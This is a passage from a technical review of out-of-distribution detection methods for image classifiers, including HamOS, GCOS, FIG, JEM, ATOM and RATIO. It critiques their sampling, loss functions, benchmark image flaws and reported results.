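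The energy also does not depend on how probability is divided among the known classes. With cat, dog and truck as the known classes, the probabilities (0.97, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.48, 0.48, 0.03) both leave u = 0.01, so they have the same energy. This matters less than it does for FIG, because for an OOD input both outputs make the error that the extra class is meant to correct.

### A sign error in the proof

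Wang and colleagues offer a proof that training makes 1 − u proportional to the density of the training data. The proof assumes that the samples come from a density proportional to u, but their energy gives a density proportional to 1/u. This matters because sampling in proportion to u would produce features for which the network's uncertainty is already high, and would find few confident errors.

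The method can still do roughly what they intended. Let p be the density of the ID data in the space where the chains run, and assume that this space is bounded and that the network separates the known classes perfectly. For samples drawn from 1/u, the second term of the loss has the same gradient as λ log Z, where Z is the integral of 1/u. Training therefore minimises

$$-\int p\,\log(1-u)\,dz + \lambda \log \int \frac{1}{u}\,dz$$

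Setting the derivative with respect to u at each point to zero gives

$$\frac{u^2}{1-u} = \frac{\lambda}{Z\,p}$$

The left-hand side increases with u, so u is higher where the data are rarer. If the right-hand side is 0.01 at some point, u is 0.10 there, 0.62 where the data are a hundred times rarer, and 0.99 where they are ten thousand times rarer. These values are not proportional to rarity, but their order is correct. Real training will only approximate this, since the chains are short and the features change along with the network.

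### Calibration results

The table shows expected calibration error in percent on four datasets. Label smoothing trains on slightly softened labels. DBLE (distance-based learning from errors) was the strongest competitor.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Label smoothing | JEM | DBLE | EOW-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.73 | 1.68 | 1.56 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.30 | 2.70 | 3.30 | 1.50 | 1.57 |
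| CIFAR-100 | 19.1 | 3.30 | 2.46 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 25.2 | 5.60 | 5.42 | 3.60 | 3.45 |

EOW-Softmax improves greatly on ordinary training and clearly on JEM, while its accuracy stays within 0.6 points of ordinary training. Its lead over DBLE is very small, and DBLE is slightly better on CIFAR-10. Label smoothing achieves most of the improvement on the three photograph datasets without any sampling.

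These figures come from ordinary test images, so they don't show whether the chains found errors on OOD inputs. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues mixed the CIFAR-100 test set with OOD images and kept only predictions with a confidence above 0.75. They counted every prediction on an OOD image as wrong. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, 69.0% of their model's remaining predictions were correct, compared with 63.2% for JEM and 58.9% for ordinary training. With SVHN, the figures were 32.7%, 30.8% and 26.9%.

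The SVHN result is an improvement but still poor. The classifier labels 71% of CIFAR-100 images correctly. If it is at least that accurate on the CIFAR-100 images it accepts, they make up at most 46% of all accepted images, and the rest are SVHN house numbers.

### HamOS

*Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li and Zhang, 2025) introduces HamOS, which samples features by their distance from the ID data. HamOS fine-tunes a trained classifier for 20 epochs. It adds a second output branch that turns each image into a vector of 128 features (256 for ImageNet) and scales the vector to length 1, so every image becomes a point on a sphere. This scaling also solves the problem of unbounded features.

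HamOS keeps up to 1,000 recent features of each class in memory and generates virtual outliers for every training batch.

1. Pair each class with its four nearest classes. For each pair, start a chain at the midpoint between the two class means, scaled back to length 1.
2. Measure the distance from the current point to its k-th nearest stored feature in each of the two classes, with k = 200 for CIFAR. The average of the two distances, D, is the target density, so the energy is −log D.
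3. Run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in a version where each step rotates the point around the sphere, so it never leaves the surface. One round has three steps of size 0.1.
4. Discard the proposed point if it seems to lie inside a class, and otherwise apply the usual acceptance rule.
5. Repeat for five rounds and collect the points. With ten classes, this gives up to 200 virtual outliers.

The energy in HamOS does not include the classifier's logits, so HamOS searches for points far from two classes whether or not the classifier is confident about them.

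The energy varies surprisingly little over the sphere. Suppose two class means are at right angles and every feature equals its class mean. The density at points on the sphere is then proportional to the following values.

| Point | Average distance D |
|---|---|
| Mean of either class | 0.71 |
| Midpoint between them | 0.77 |
| Any point at right angles to both | 1.41 |
| Point opposite the midpoint | 1.85 |

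The mean of a class scores almost as high as the midpoint between two classes, because it is close to one class but far from the other. Real classes are more spread out. Li and Zhang found that CIFAR-10 features typically lie about 35° from their class mean. At that spread, the class mean would score about 1.01 and the midpoint 0.92, so sampling by energy alone would favor the class mean.

For this reason, HamOS applies a rejection rule in the fourth step. It estimates how densely each class's stored features surround the proposed point and converts the densities into shares that add up to 1. If the largest share is more than $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.11, times the largest share at the starting midpoint, HamOS rejects the point. A large share means that the point clearly belongs with one class, so the shares are a kind of confidence. FIG searches for inputs that the classifier assigns confidently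 to one class, whereas HamOS discards features of roughly that kind, so if its outliers are hard, it is because they lie between classes.

### Why the chains should not converge

In 128 dimensions, almost every point on a sphere is nearly at right angles to any two given directions. The target density at such points is only about twice that at the midpoint, so a converged chain would produce almost uniformly random points. Most of these would be easy to recognise as OOD. Li and Zhang say they do not need convergence and instead want a sequence of points at many different distances. HamOS is therefore another short-run sampler whose output depends on where it starts and how far it moves.

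With the published settings, the energy function may have little effect on the chains. The momentum has 127 independent components with variance 1, so the average kinetic energy is about 63, while the potential energy differs by less than 1 between any two rows of the table. A point with that much momentum will move almost as if there were no energy function.

Each round also moves the chain surprisingly far. The momentum has a typical length of 11.3, so three steps of size 0.1 rotate the point by about 3.4 radians, or 190°. With these values, the first round would carry a chain from the midpoint to nearly the opposite side of the sphere, and the second would bring it most of the way back. The software may scale the momentum down, which would make the motion more gradual.

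In an appendix, Li and Zhang compare Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with a random walk, MALA and two variants that adapt the momentum to recent positions, and record how long each takes to generate a batch. All the gradient-based samplers led to better detection than the random walk. Li and Zhang conclude that the distance-based target is the crucial component. Based on the calculation above, another possible explanation is that the samplers differ in how far they move.

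The loss on the virtual outliers has a problem as well. HamOS computes a probability $p_j$ for each of the C classes from the outlier's similarity to the class means, and minimises

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C} \log p_j$$

The loss is meant to make the outlier improbable under every class, but probabilities that add up to 1 cannot all be small. With two classes, an even split gives a loss of −0.69, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give −2.31. Minimising this loss therefore favours confident assignments, the opposite of outlier exposure, which has a minus sign in front of the sum. The good results below suggest that the sign may be a misprint.

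### HamOS's detection results

HamOS detects OOD inputs by their distance to the k-th nearest ID feature, without using the classifier's confidence. The table gives the average FPR95 over five OOD datasets for CIFAR and four for ImageNet. VOS and NPOS are earlier methods that generate virtual outliers without Markov chains. CIDER trains the features to form compact, well-separated classes and uses no outliers.

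| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| HamOS | 10.48% | 46.68% | 44.59% |
| NPOS | 14.39% | 51.41% | 50.41% |
| CIDER | 16.28% | 49.64% | 46.31% |
| VOS | 42.37% | 58.55% | 45.96% |

The comparison with CIDER is the most informative, because HamOS includes CIDER's loss by default. Adding the virtual outliers and an ordinary classification loss reduced FPR95 by 5.8 points on CIFAR-10, 3.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on ImageNet. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two additions.

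The large gap to VOS on CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence about the outliers, because much of it probably comes from the score. VOS normally uses the energy. Before any fine-tuning, Li and Zhang's classifier had an FPR95 of about 42% when they scored inputs by JEM's energy and about 23% when they used nearest-neighbour distance. VOS's results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 21 points.

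On ImageNet, HamOS has the lowest average but is not the best on any of the four OOD datasets. On SUN, for example, VOS gets 48.1% and HamOS gets 51.1%. HamOS does better on average because none of its results is very bad, and its average is one point lower than that of the runner-up, PALM.

Li and Zhang also tested OOD datasets that resemble the ID data. HamOS beat every other method with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet as the OOD data. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet as OOD, no method was consistently best. Points between classes seem to help less when there are a hundred classes and the OOD images look much like the ID images.

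Classification accuracy fell by about half a point on both CIFAR datasets. Generating the outliers took about as long as in VOS and NPOS, and less time than NPOS on ImageNet.

HamOS is not the first method to generate outliers with Markov chains instead of Gaussian sampling, although Li and Zhang describe it that way. EOW-Softmax ran Langevin chains in feature space and trained on the results four years earlier, and FIG did so in pixel space in the same year. HamOS may still be the first to use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for this, or to base the target distribution on distance from the data.

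### Gaussian sampling

VOS (virtual outlier synthesis, 2022) fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, draws samples from it and keeps the least likely ones. It then trains the network to distinguish them from real features by their energy. The sampling requires no gradients, and the samples are independent.

The Gaussian assumption is a weakness when a class has a curved or lopsided shape in feature space, because the fitted Gaussian may assign low likelihood to points in the middle of real data and high likelihood to points in a gap. NPOS (non-parametric outlier synthesis, 2023) avoids this assumption. It selects the ID features farthest from their neighbours and adds Gaussian noise around them, which places the outliers near the edge of the data whatever its shape.

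According to Li and Zhang, VOS can put outliers inside the known classes, and NPOS tends to produce outliers that cluster together. Their evidence includes t-SNE plots, which don't reliably show distances. They also report that the detection scores of HamOS's outliers cover a wider range, which is better evidence of variety.

### Directions in which the data hardly vary

In *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (GCOS), Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) choose the direction of each outlier more deliberately. If the features of a class hardly vary in some direction, even a small shift in that direction is unusual.

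1. Use principal component analysis to find the directions in which the features of a class vary most. Set aside those that together explain 90% of the variance and keep the rest.
2. Start at the class mean μ and move a distance α along one of the remaining directions v, which gives the outlier μ + αv.
3. Choose α so that the outlier is slightly stranger than most real features. Strangeness is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which divides the squared deviation in each direction by the variance in that direction. It has to fall between the 95th and 99th percentiles for held-out ID images.

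If the 128 features of a class followed a Gaussian distribution, these percentiles would be about 155 and 168. An ordinary feature vector at the lower limit deviates by a typical 1.1 standard deviations in every direction. A GCOS outlier has the same total squared deviation, but all of it is in one direction, 12.5 to 13 standard deviations from the mean. Real feature vectors are therefore unlikely to be near the outlier, even though its overall distance from the class is not large.

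Karzanov and Detyniecki tested GCOS on OOD images that closely resemble the ID data, such as unfamiliar breeds of dog. The table gives the AUROC. The last column is the average of five runs with different random seeds, which they report separately.

| Dataset | VOS | GCOS, main result | GCOS, five-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 94.71% | 99.50% | 92.90% |
| Dog breeds | 99.25% | 99.55% | 97.39% |
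| Defective industrial parts | 80.37% | 95.61% | 98.71% |
| Retinal diseases | 70.52% | 79.23% | 76.60% |

GCOS beats VOS on all four datasets in the main results, but its five-run average is worse than VOS's score on two of them. On the dog breeds, GCOS's FPR95 was 0% in the main result and 24% on average. GCOS's advantage seems real on industrial parts and retinal images but may be luck on the other two datasets. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the two methods were almost equal, with average AUROCs of 94.3% for GCOS and 94.1% for VOS.

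The GCOS loss seems to have the wrong sign too. It rewards the network for giving outliers lower energy than ID features, while the detector classifies high-energy inputs as OOD. A similar reversal may explain an odd result in an appendix, where Karzanov and Detyniecki replace the energy score with a statistical test based on held-out images. For the dog breeds, the AUROC of the energy-based version fell to 2.4%. They blame the small number of held-out images, but too little data would push the AUROC toward 50%, whereas a value near zero means that the test ranked nearly all the images in the wrong order.

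GCOS avoids both chains and image generation, but it is slow when there are many classes. Generating the outliers takes 36 milliseconds per batch with ten classes and 3.8 seconds with a thousand. With batches of 256 images, the latter would add more than five hours to each pass through ImageNet. GCOS finds α by a 15-step search, but it could avoid most of this time by solving a single quadratic equation, because the squared Mahalanobis distance along a straight line is quadratic in α.

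### Do the chains help?

The published results do not show whether chains are worth using in feature space. Karzanov and Detyniecki discuss HamOS but leave it out of their experiments, so HamOS and GCOS can be compared only through VOS, and their tests used different OOD datasets and detection scores. On CIFAR-10, HamOS had a much lower FPR95 than VOS, while GCOS had a higher one (43% compared with 36%).

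A fairer test would keep the network, the loss and the detection score the same and change only the source of the virtual outliers. For HamOS, one control is to rotate each midpoint by a random angle in a random direction and apply the same rejection rule. If this worked as well, the energy and its gradient would be unnecessary.

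## Training on the samples and measuring the effect

FIG trains a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on the images its chains generate. This improved OOD detection on every network and dataset in the published tests, but some of the improvement probably comes from flaws in the test images. The tests also don't show whether Langevin sampling works better than a plain gradient search.

### FIG's training objective

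Zhao and colleagues adjust the classifier's weights to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ID}}[-\log p(y \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{samples}}[H(x')]$$

The training loss has two terms. The first is the ordinary classification loss, and the second rewards high entropy in the classifier's predictions on the generated images x′. Each update uses a batch of training images and one generated image for every ten in the batch. Training continues until the Langevin chains rarely reach images that the classifier labels with high confidence.

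The learning rate is 0.001, the same as at the end of the original training. Both loss terms are averages with equal weight, so one generated image counts as much as ten training images.

Outlier exposure has the same ideal output on OOD inputs, with equal probabilities for all classes, but a different gradient. The derivative of its loss with respect to logit y is p(y | x′) − 1/K, which is large when the classifier is confident, while the derivative of the entropy shrinks toward zero as confidence approaches 1. The table compares the two derivatives for the largest of ten logits, with the remaining probability split evenly among the other nine classes.

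| Confidence | Size of derivative, entropy reward | Size of derivative, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.067 | 0.89 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0011 | 0.90 |

The entropy reward is therefore weakest on the most confident errors. It still lowered average confidence on generated CIFAR-10 images from nearly 1 to about 0.1. Outlier exposure's loss might do this in fewer updates, but Zhao and colleagues did not compare the two.

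They do consider what happens if some chains produce ID images. If every sample were ID, they point out, the objective would reduce to the confidence penalty, a known regularisation method that can improve accuracy on new images. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the penalty has the same weight as the classification loss. Suppose a share s of the samples has the same distribution as the training images. With ten classes, the confidence c that minimises the loss on those images satisfies

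$$\frac{1}{c} = s \log\frac{9c}{1-c}$$

The solution is 0.9996 if a tenth of the samples are ID, 0.68 if half are, and 0.48 if all are. In the experiments, confidence stayed high on training images but fell sharply on the samples, which means that few of the samples can have resembled training images. This is better evidence than the t-SNE plots for the assumption that most samples are OOD.

### How JEM uses its samples

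JEM needs samples for a different reason, which is to fit a density to the training images. Grathwohl and colleagues raise log p(x) on those images, and because log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z, changing the weights θ also changes Z. The gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p(x) = -\nabla_\theta E(x) + \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p}\big[\nabla_\theta E(x')\big]$$

The second part comes from Z and is an average over the model's distribution, so JEM needs a sampler to estimate it. Each update lowers the energy of training images and raises the energy of samples. When the samples have the same distribution as the training images, the two parts cancel on average.

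A chain that produces a realistic dog image therefore counts as a success in JEM, whereas FIG would penalise the classifier's confidence in that image. Raising a sample's energy also does not always correct a confident error. For example, changing the logits from (10, 0, 0) to (5, −5, −5) raises JEM's energy by 5 but leaves the confidence at 0.9999.

Grathwohl and colleagues tested detection with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The table gives the AUROC for an ordinary classifier and for three scores computed from JEM. CelebA contains photographs of faces, and the last column uses blends of CIFAR-10 images.

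| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, confidence | 93% | 85% | 62% | 77% |
| JEM, confidence | 89% | 87% | 79% | 75% |
| JEM, density | 67% | 67% | 75% | 65% |
| JEM, gradient size | 83% | 82% | 79% | 78% |

The score in the last row measures how slowly log p(x) changes around an input. An input can have high density while the inputs around it have low density, but such inputs almost never occur in real samples. This score did better than the density on all four datasets. JEM's confidence did better than the ordinary classifier's mainly on faces, and it did worse on SVHN and the blends. Fitting a density to the training data thus does not reliably correct a classifier's confidence away from that data.

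### FIG's detection results

Zhao and colleagues tested four network architectures on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their OOD images came from LSUN (scenes), TinyImageNet (a reduced ImageNet), and Caltech256 and COCO (both everyday objects). They used a resized and a cropped version of each collection, making eight test sets.

The table compares FIG with five other training methods by average AUROC over the eight test sets. The most informative comparison is with a control that runs FIG's training loop on Gaussian noise instead of generated images. MIXUP trains on blends of two training images, and DeConf-C* retrains the network with a modified output and no OOD images. Of the remaining two methods, one trains on adversarial examples and the other on images from a generative adversarial network.

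| ID data | Network | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Best of the other four | FIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ResNet18 | 92.1 | 98.0 | 97.1 | 98.5 |
| SVHN | VGG19 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 97.6 | 98.1 |
| SVHN | ShuffleNetV2 | 96.7 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
| SVHN | DenseNet100 | 91.3 | 94.2 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 91.2 | 91.7 | 92.6 | 95.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG19 | 88.2 | 87.8 | 92.5 | 92.2 |
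| CIFAR-10 | ShuffleNetV2 | 88.7 | 83.5 | 91.9 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet100 | 90.8 | 90.7 | 94.2 | 94.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 82.6 | 82.1 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG19 | 76.1 | 78.9 | 81.3 | 82.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ShuffleNetV2 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 80.2 | 81.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet100 | 83.0 | 80.6 | 91.6 | 93.1 |

FIG improved on ordinary training in all twelve cases, by 2 to 10 points. It had the highest average in ten, tied with DeConf-C* in one, and lost to MIXUP on CIFAR-10 with VGG19, although the paper describes FIG as the best method on every architecture.

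The chains' contribution depends on the ID data. On SVHN with a ResNet18, plain noise accounts for 5.9 of FIG's 6.4-point gain, so the chains add only 0.5 points. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, noise helps little or makes detection worse, and nearly all of the gain comes from replacing the noise with generated images.

FIG also did well on the larger images of MiniImageNet, where Zhao and colleagues tested only a ResNet18. It came first on all six OOD sets, which included flowers, textures and Caltech256 objects. Its average AUROC was 84.4%, compared with 81.4% for DeConf-C* and 78.9% for Gaussian noise.

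### What happened to accuracy

A method could improve detection by making the classifier worse at its original task. To account for this, Zhao and colleagues report the harmonic mean of AUROC and accuracy, but their printed values are about half what they should be. The harmonic mean of two numbers a and b is 2ab/(a + b), which always lies between them. For CIFAR-10, the paper gives 46.6 for ordinary training and 47.5 for FIG, although both AUROC and accuracy are above 90%. They probably used ab/(a + b).

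Doubling the values leaves the ranking of the methods unchanged and makes it possible to work out the accuracies. The paper does not specify whether the figures describe the ResNet18, but if they do, they imply the following.

| ID data | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, FIG | Accuracy, DeConf-C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 95.0% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 76.5% | 74.5% |

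Because the printed values are rounded, each of these figures is uncertain by about 0.3 points. FIG therefore seems to have lowered accuracy by less than about one point. DeConf-C* lost more accuracy on CIFAR-100, but its drop on CIFAR-10 was too small to be the significant sacrifice the paper describes.

### The ablations

Zhao and colleagues also changed parts of FIG to find out which ones matter. They varied the number of generated images and included runs with none, where the classifier only received more training on ID data. These runs did worse than FIG's usual setting of one generated image for every ten training images, so extra training alone does not explain FIG's gain.

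Detection also got worse when the chains used a frozen copy of the original classifier, and it generally got even worse when they used a frozen network with a different architecture. Both networks were frozen, so freezing cannot explain the second decline. Different architectures therefore seem to share only some of their confident errors.

Starting FIG from random weights also gave worse results than fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues say this is because an untrained network cannot yet guide the chains to useful errors. But this run lasted 200 epochs and started with a learning rate 100 times that of fine-tuning, so the starting weights are not the only possible cause.

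No experiment removed the Gaussian noise from the chains. Without it, FIG's sampler is an ordinary gradient search from a random image, which might work equally well. The noise could help by making the samples more varied, but random starting images and early stopping also add variety. Running the same training loop with the noise switched off would test whether it matters. Without that comparison, FIG's results support training on confident inputs but don't show that Langevin dynamics is a better way to find them.

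The tables also don't report how much results varied between runs. Li and Zhang, who repeated their runs, found a standard deviation of 0.7 points in the average AUROC of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. Chance could easily explain a lead as small as FIG's 0.2 points over DeConf-C* with ShuffleNetV2, but it is very unlikely to explain a gain over ordinary training in all twelve cases.

### Flaws in the test images

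Two of FIG's four OOD collections have known defects. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the ODIN detector, cropped or shrank LSUN and TinyImageNet images to 32 × 32 pixels. Many later papers reused the resulting files. Zhao and colleagues say they follow ODIN's resizing and cropping method.

The shrunken images contain artificial noise. *CSI* (2020) demonstrated this with a score that ignores content and measures only how far the difference between neighbouring pixels departs from the training average. The score detected the shrunken images surprisingly well but failed on versions that the paper had resized correctly. The likely cause is nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies single pixels from the original instead of averaging over an area. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) resized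 LSUN in several ways and found that the nearest-neighbour version was closest to the standard files and gave existing detectors unusually low false positive rates.

The cropped files have a different defect. According to *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019), every image has a black frame two pixels wide, apparently by mistake. Removing the frame changed the results of several detectors.

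FIG's results show signs of the first defect. The table gives FIG's average lead in AUROC over the Gaussian-noise control for the four CIFAR-10 networks.

| OOD images | Resized | Cropped |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN and TinyImageNet | 9.3 points | 4.2 points |
| Caltech256 and COCO | 2.6 points | 4.4 points |

FIG's lead is more than three times as large on the resized images with known artefacts as on the other resized images. Its samples are noisy images that the classifier labels confidently, so training on them may make the classifier less confident on images with pixel-level noise. But the black frames do not seem to have favoured FIG over the control. FIG still leads on Caltech256 and COCO with every network, so the artefacts inflate its advantage but don't account for all of it.

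COCO's object types include airplanes, cars, birds, cats, dogs, horses, boats and trucks, which correspond to eight of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Zhao and colleagues do not mention removing pictures of these objects. If they left those pictures in, the test counts a confident prediction of "dog" as an error even when the picture shows a dog.

The choice of test sets also makes it hard to compare FIG with newer methods such as HamOS. Li and Zhang tested CIFAR classifiers on MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 and LSUN, so only LSUN appears in both papers. For CIFAR-10, HamOS has an average AUROC of 97.1%, two points higher than FIG, but this may not mean that HamOS is the better method. The baseline, which uses the confidence of an ordinary classifier, has almost the same average in the two papers for CIFAR-10 (91.1% and 91.2%) but differs by more than five points for CIFAR-100 (77.3% and 82.6%),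 which suggests that the test sets are not equally difficult. HamOS also used a larger network and a different detection score, and Li and Zhang did not include FIG in their comparison.

### Training on the worst case

Other methods train on inputs that a classifier labels with high confidence, which they find by adversarial search. This search is not presented as sampling from a distribution. The closest of these methods to FIG is ACET (adversarial confidence enhancing training), which Hein and colleagues used to penalise confidence near noise images. Half of each batch is smoothed noise. The search around each noise image takes 40 steps of projected gradient descent and can change each pixel value by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1.

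The table gives the AUROC for CIFAR-10, along with a control that trains on the noise images without searching.

| OOD images | Ordinary training | Noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | 3.5% | 3.2% | 99.9% |
| SVHN | 85.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| LSUN classrooms | 87.2% | 86.4% | 85.8% |

ACET's search was essential for resisting adjusted noise, even when the test used 200 steps, five times as many as in training, but it made almost no difference on photographs. FIG also starts from noise, yet it improved detection of photographs in CIFAR-10 tests where plain noise did not. This may be because FIG's chains can reach any image, while ACET's search must stay near its starting point. The flawed test images could also explain some of the difference. Running both methods on the same networks and test sets would help settle this.

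Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, started the search from web photographs instead of noise. Their method, RATIO, also runs ordinary adversarial training on the ID images:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ID}}\Big[\max_{\|z-x\|\le\epsilon_i} -\log p(y \mid z)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{OOD}}\Big[\max_{\|z-x\|\le\epsilon_o} -\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p(k \mid z)\Big]$$

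The second term applies outlier exposure to the worst image within a distance $\epsilon_o$ of each photograph. In the CIFAR-10 experiments $\epsilon_o$ is 1, or 0.018 per pixel value if the attack spreads the change evenly. The table gives average AUROC over several OOD datasets, before and after an attack with the same limit.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | AUROC after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
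| Ordinary | 96.2% | 94.2% | 1.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4% | 96.5% | 8.7% |
| JEM | 92.8% | 75.0% | 14.6% |
| ACET, starting from photographs | 94.1% | 94.7% | 81.9% |
| RATIO | 93.5% | 95.0% | 84.3% |

These results contradict Grathwohl and colleagues' suggestion that JEM avoids confident predictions on meaningless images. A small change to an OOD image usually made JEM rank it above real CIFAR-10 photographs.

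RATIO's main benefit is its resistance to attack. Outlier exposure detected unaltered OOD images better and didn't reduce accuracy. The difference was larger on CIFAR-100, where RATIO had an accuracy of 74.4% and an AUROC of 86.9%, compared with 81.4% and 91.9% for outlier exposure.

Searching for hard examples during training can also fail without warning. Augustin and colleagues could not train a good ACET model with a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, apparently because the attack stopped finding confident images at some point. Adding adversarial training on ID images seemed to prevent this. FIG's chains could fail in the same way.

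*ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) selects photographs and then attacks them. Its classifier has an extra class for OOD inputs, and each epoch has four steps.

1. Draw 400,000 images at random from a large web collection.
2. Sort them by the probability the classifier gives to the extra class, lowest first, so the hardest come first.
3. For CIFAR-10, skip the hardest 50,000 and keep the next 100,000. For CIFAR-100, skip the hardest 200,000.
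4. Train on the selected images. In half of each batch, first adjust the pixels to lower the probability of the extra class.

FIG keeps only the highest-confidence inputs it can find, but ATOM worked best on a validation set when it left out the hardest examples. Some of those examples may well show the known classes, since nobody has checked the collection image by image.

The results below are average FPR95 over six OOD datasets, for unaltered images and for images with small adversarial changes.

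| Method | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, confidence | 50.5% | 100% | 78.1% | 100% |
| Outlier exposure | 3.7% | 99.9% | 49.2% | 100% |
| ACET | 12.3% | 74.5% | 50.9% | 76.3% |
| ATOM | 1.7% | 20.6% | 32.3% | 38.7% |

ATOM's choice of photographs and its adversarial changes to them both contribute to its resistance. On attacked CIFAR-10 images, FPR95 rose to 44.3% when Chen and colleagues chose the photographs at random, and to 99.9% when they left out the adversarial changes. Much of the protection on CIFAR-10 carries over to attacks not used in training. Chen and colleagues made 75 corrupted versions of each OOD image, for example by blurring it, and kept the one that best fooled the detector. ATOM accepted 25.3% of these images, while every competing method accepted at least 56%. When they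 combined corruptions with adversarial changes, ATOM accepted 38.9% and the others at least 96%. On CIFAR-100 the protection largely failed, and ATOM accepted about 93% in both tests.

Zhao and colleagues did not attack their fine-tuned classifiers, so it is unclear whether FIG offers any similar protection.

### Do OOD detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues object to the whole approach. Confidence reflects only uncertainty about the label, and a feature-based score measures only whether the network's internal representation is unusual. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution, and they argue that no adjustment to the score or the training can fully fix this.

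Part of Li and colleagues' evidence comes from ID photographs in ImageNet. Many show several objects, so a good classifier should be uncertain about their labels. Separating these multi-object photographs from OOD images by the classifier's uncertainty gave an AUROC of only about 60%. FIG does not address this kind of error, because lowering confidence on generated images does not resolve the ambiguity in real photographs.

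Li and colleagues also estimated how much information the features of several ImageNet networks contain for separating ID from OOD inputs. For each network, they trained a linear classifier on features from both. No real detector has this advantage, yet the classifier still made errors on difficult OOD datasets, which Li and colleagues call irreducible. Even with features from a very large network with internet-scale pretraining, the classifier's AUROC was below 95%.

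That term is too strong for methods that change the network. The linear classifier measures what is linearly readable from fixed features, while FIG's penalty can change every layer. But the penalty pushes the network to learn a new feature only if the samples require it. In Li and colleagues' example of a network that had learned airplanes, cats and trucks, a feature-based detector identified dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Training on images that look like noise would not teach this network how dogs differ from cats. Zhao and colleagues never used CIFAR-100 images as OOD data for their CIFAR-10 classifiers, which is the usual test with closely related classes, so it is unclear how much FIG helps in such cases.

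Another experiment shows how much the choice of training examples matters. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards, porcupines, and a third class meant for everything else, whose training examples were cups and skyscrapers. The classifier assigned bottles and cans to the third class, but often failed to assign hamsters and mice to it, which look more like porcupines than like cups. The same limitation applies to ATOM and EOW-Softmax, which also use an extra class, and probably to FIG.

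Modelling the density of the training data does not avoid the problem. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is OOD depends on the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x | ID), and a model of the ID data gives only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with ID data from a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A detector that uses the correct ID density gets an AUROC of 85.5%. As the model's mean moves toward minus infinity, its density becomes completely wrong, but the AUROC rises to 92.1%.

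The example is a limited objection to density models, since the wrong model does better only because the OOD data happen to lie on the right. If the OOD data had a mean of −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would be 7.9%, while the correct model would still reach 85.5%. Someone who doesn't know where OOD inputs will come from should therefore prefer the correct model. The example does show that the best detector depends on the OOD distribution, so every method has to make some assumption about it. FIG relies on the assumption that the OOD inputs worth training on are those its chains can reach.

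A score can be useful in practice even if it doesn't measure exactly the right thing, which is one reply to Li and colleagues. They found that outlier exposure improved detection on most of their benchmarks with new classes, and that larger networks with broader pretraining also did better. They are partly concerned about side effects, such as lower accuracy on altered pictures of known classes. They recommend deciding first whether a system should recognise such pictures or reject them. Zhao and colleagues report accuracy only on ordinary test images, so FIG could have this side effect too.

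FIG can also have a narrower aim than detection, which is to lower a classifier's confidence on meaningless images. A classifier can assign low confidence to an input without identifying where it came from, and this is worthwhile even if it can't recognise every unfamiliar animal. AUROC is a poor measure of this because it depends only on how the inputs rank. A classifier with a confidence of 0.9999 on every ID image and 0.99 on every OOD image would have an AUROC of 100%, despite its high confidence on the OOD images. The average confidence on OOD photographs, before and after an attack, would be a more direct measure.
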